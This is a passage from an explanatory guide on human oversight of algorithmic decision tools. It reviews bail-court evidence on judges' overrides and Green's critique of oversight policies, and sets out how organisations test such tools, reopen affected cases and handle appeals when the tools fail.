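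A pass also goes out of date because the AI now does the work that kept reviewers in practice, as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out. Repeating the test once a year and after any major update would be reasonable.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

The best evidence on overrides comes from American bail courts, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored the risk that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, which made 18% overall.

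A strict judge will see less misconduct simply by releasing fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share, lowest risk first

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those 80 (20%) miss court or are arrested. If only 14 (17.5%) of the 80 defendants the algorithm scored lowest would have missed court or been arrested, the judge's discretion has raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

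Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could compare misconduct under stricter and more lenient judges, and extend that trend to estimate what would happen if everyone below a given score went free.

In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better to choose their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

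The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate showed no clear change.

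The 90% figure does not carry over to HR or safeguarding. Bail judges had one legal aim, which the researchers could measure, but there is no comparable measure for disciplinary sanctions. The judges also generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, whereas a disciplinary hearing can bring out facts that no software had. In child protection, the Larimer teams who could see a risk score did at least as well as the score alone was estimated to do. Recruitment is closer to bail because an employer can measure some results of hiring. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who more often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse hires.

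Counting overrides cannot identify good decision-makers here either. It is more useful to ask what information the person had that the tool lacked. A hearing chair has a good reason to depart from a proposed finding if the employee produced a rota, but not if the chair "had a feeling about him". A council should also look for sudden changes. If its managers open far more investigations in the month after a child's death makes the news, it should check whether the referrals had become more serious.

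Organisations should be slow to rank individuals, however. The estimates for the bail judges were generally too imprecise to assess them individually, even with about 600 cases each on average, and few managers will chair that many disciplinary hearings in a career.

Scrutiny can make matters worse if it falls only on people who disagree with the software. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but defendants' misconduct changed little. Albright, an economist who also studied bail, found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She suggests that a mistake is less damaging to a judge when an algorithm supported the decision. Employers should therefore check a sample of decisions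 that follow the software's recommendation, as well as those that override it.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

All these checks rely on the assumption that human oversight can work if an organisation does it well. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments are not justified in assuming this. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they required oversight despite hardly any evidence that people could provide it. The research he reviews suggests that people often follow an algorithm's bad advice and reject its good advice, and that explaining the algorithm does little to help.

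Green thinks policies that require a person to check a tool do harm as well as failing to prevent it. An agency can justify using a faulty tool by pointing to the person who checks it, and its leaders can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green's example is the Detroit police, who arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds him and the suppliers more responsible than the officers, because they chose to put the system into use.

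Green also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that may never change a decision. An employer has the same problem if it buys a ranking tool and then forbids recruiters to let the rankings influence them.

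His remedy is to put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to make a written case that the tool suits the decision and is accurate enough. It would also have to run experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the tool, to show that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, and the agency would monitor overrides afterwards. If there were no evidence that the tool improved human decisions, staff would decide without it.

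One could reply that the evidence has improved since Green wrote. The Larimer trial suggests that staff can use a score well, and Green acknowledges that Allegheny's screeners overrode many wrong scores. This evidence weakens the case for his general pessimism but supports his proposal, since Larimer's managers know about the benefit only because the county allowed a trial.

A more serious objection is that he requires proof only for using the tool. If the evidence is missing, he falls back on unaided human judgement, which most organisations haven't tested either. A fairer experiment would compare people alone, the tool alone and the two together on the same past cases. If managers working alone were the least accurate, withholding the tool from them would also need to be justified.

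Besides catching errors, a named person can listen to the employee and answer for the result. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the EU's AI Act, accepts much of the criticism of oversight but still considers it a necessary safeguard. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats it as one layer of a larger system for managing risk, and expects it to reduce the harm that human intervention can itself cause. But oversight can't make up for a bad tool, and Green is right that if an organisation needs its staff to override a tool constantly, it should improve the tool or stop using it.

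His proposal would also be expensive, and a care home with 40 staff cannot hold a public consultation on its rota software. It can still do the central part, which is to run the seeded test above and show the results to staff representatives before it adopts the tool. The test takes 25 hours of reviewers' time, plus the time to prepare the cases. A council could also ask its elected members to approve the tool in public, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology.

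### When the checks fail

The organisation should decide what counts as failure before it runs a test, or whoever bought the tool will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The pass mark should be higher for court reports than for a first sift of applications. A serious error that gets through in a real case should count as a failure whatever the test results were.

The system owner should switch off the tool's output for the decision concerned the same day, and keep a copy of the settings and logs. Staff then go back to working without it, which the senior officer needs to have planned for. But if a trial has shown that the tool helps, as with a good risk score, a council might protect children better by keeping it and adding a second reader. Sometimes a single reviewer is at fault, and the ICO tells organisations to have a process for reviewing that person's decisions again.

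**The organisation should reopen the affected cases.** The decision records should show which cases the tool was used in. The review should go back at least to the last test the team passed, and further if the fault is older. In the example with a 20% catch rate and no wrong overrides, the reviewers agreed with the tool 990 times and were wrong in 40 of those cases. Rereading a random 100 would find about four of the 40, which is enough to confirm the problem but leaves about 36 people with the wrong decision. Rereading all 990 would take about 50 hours. The review should start with closed referrals about children, where delay is most dangerous, and then move to dismissals and to applicants for jobs that are still open.

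The organisation should write to the people affected before it finishes rereading, because legal time limits may be running. The letter should explain what the tool did in their case, what the organisation is checking and how they can send in evidence. If software in effect made the decision, they also have legal rights to contest it. In a safeguarding case, a social worker should first consider whether a letter could put someone in danger. Courts, agencies and other employers that relied on a faulty record need a correction too.

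**The organisation should let people appeal to someone who has not seen the AI output.** A colleague removes the AI output from the file, including any passages copied into the investigation report or outcome letter. The appeal manager, who should have had no part in the original decision, then works from what is left and anything the person appealing wants to add.

The person appealing should still be able to see the AI output, since they may want to show what it left out. If they quote it in their appeal, the appeal manager will read that part, but that is the person's choice. If the complaint is about the tool itself, the system owner should answer it separately, after the appeal manager has recorded the decision.

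A successful appeal should lead to a remedy as well as an apology. The employer can reinstate an employee or withdraw a warning. It usually can't give an applicant a job that someone else now holds, but it can offer an interview for the next similar vacancy. The tool should stay off until the team passes another test with planted errors. These errors should be new, because the reviewers will remember the old ones.
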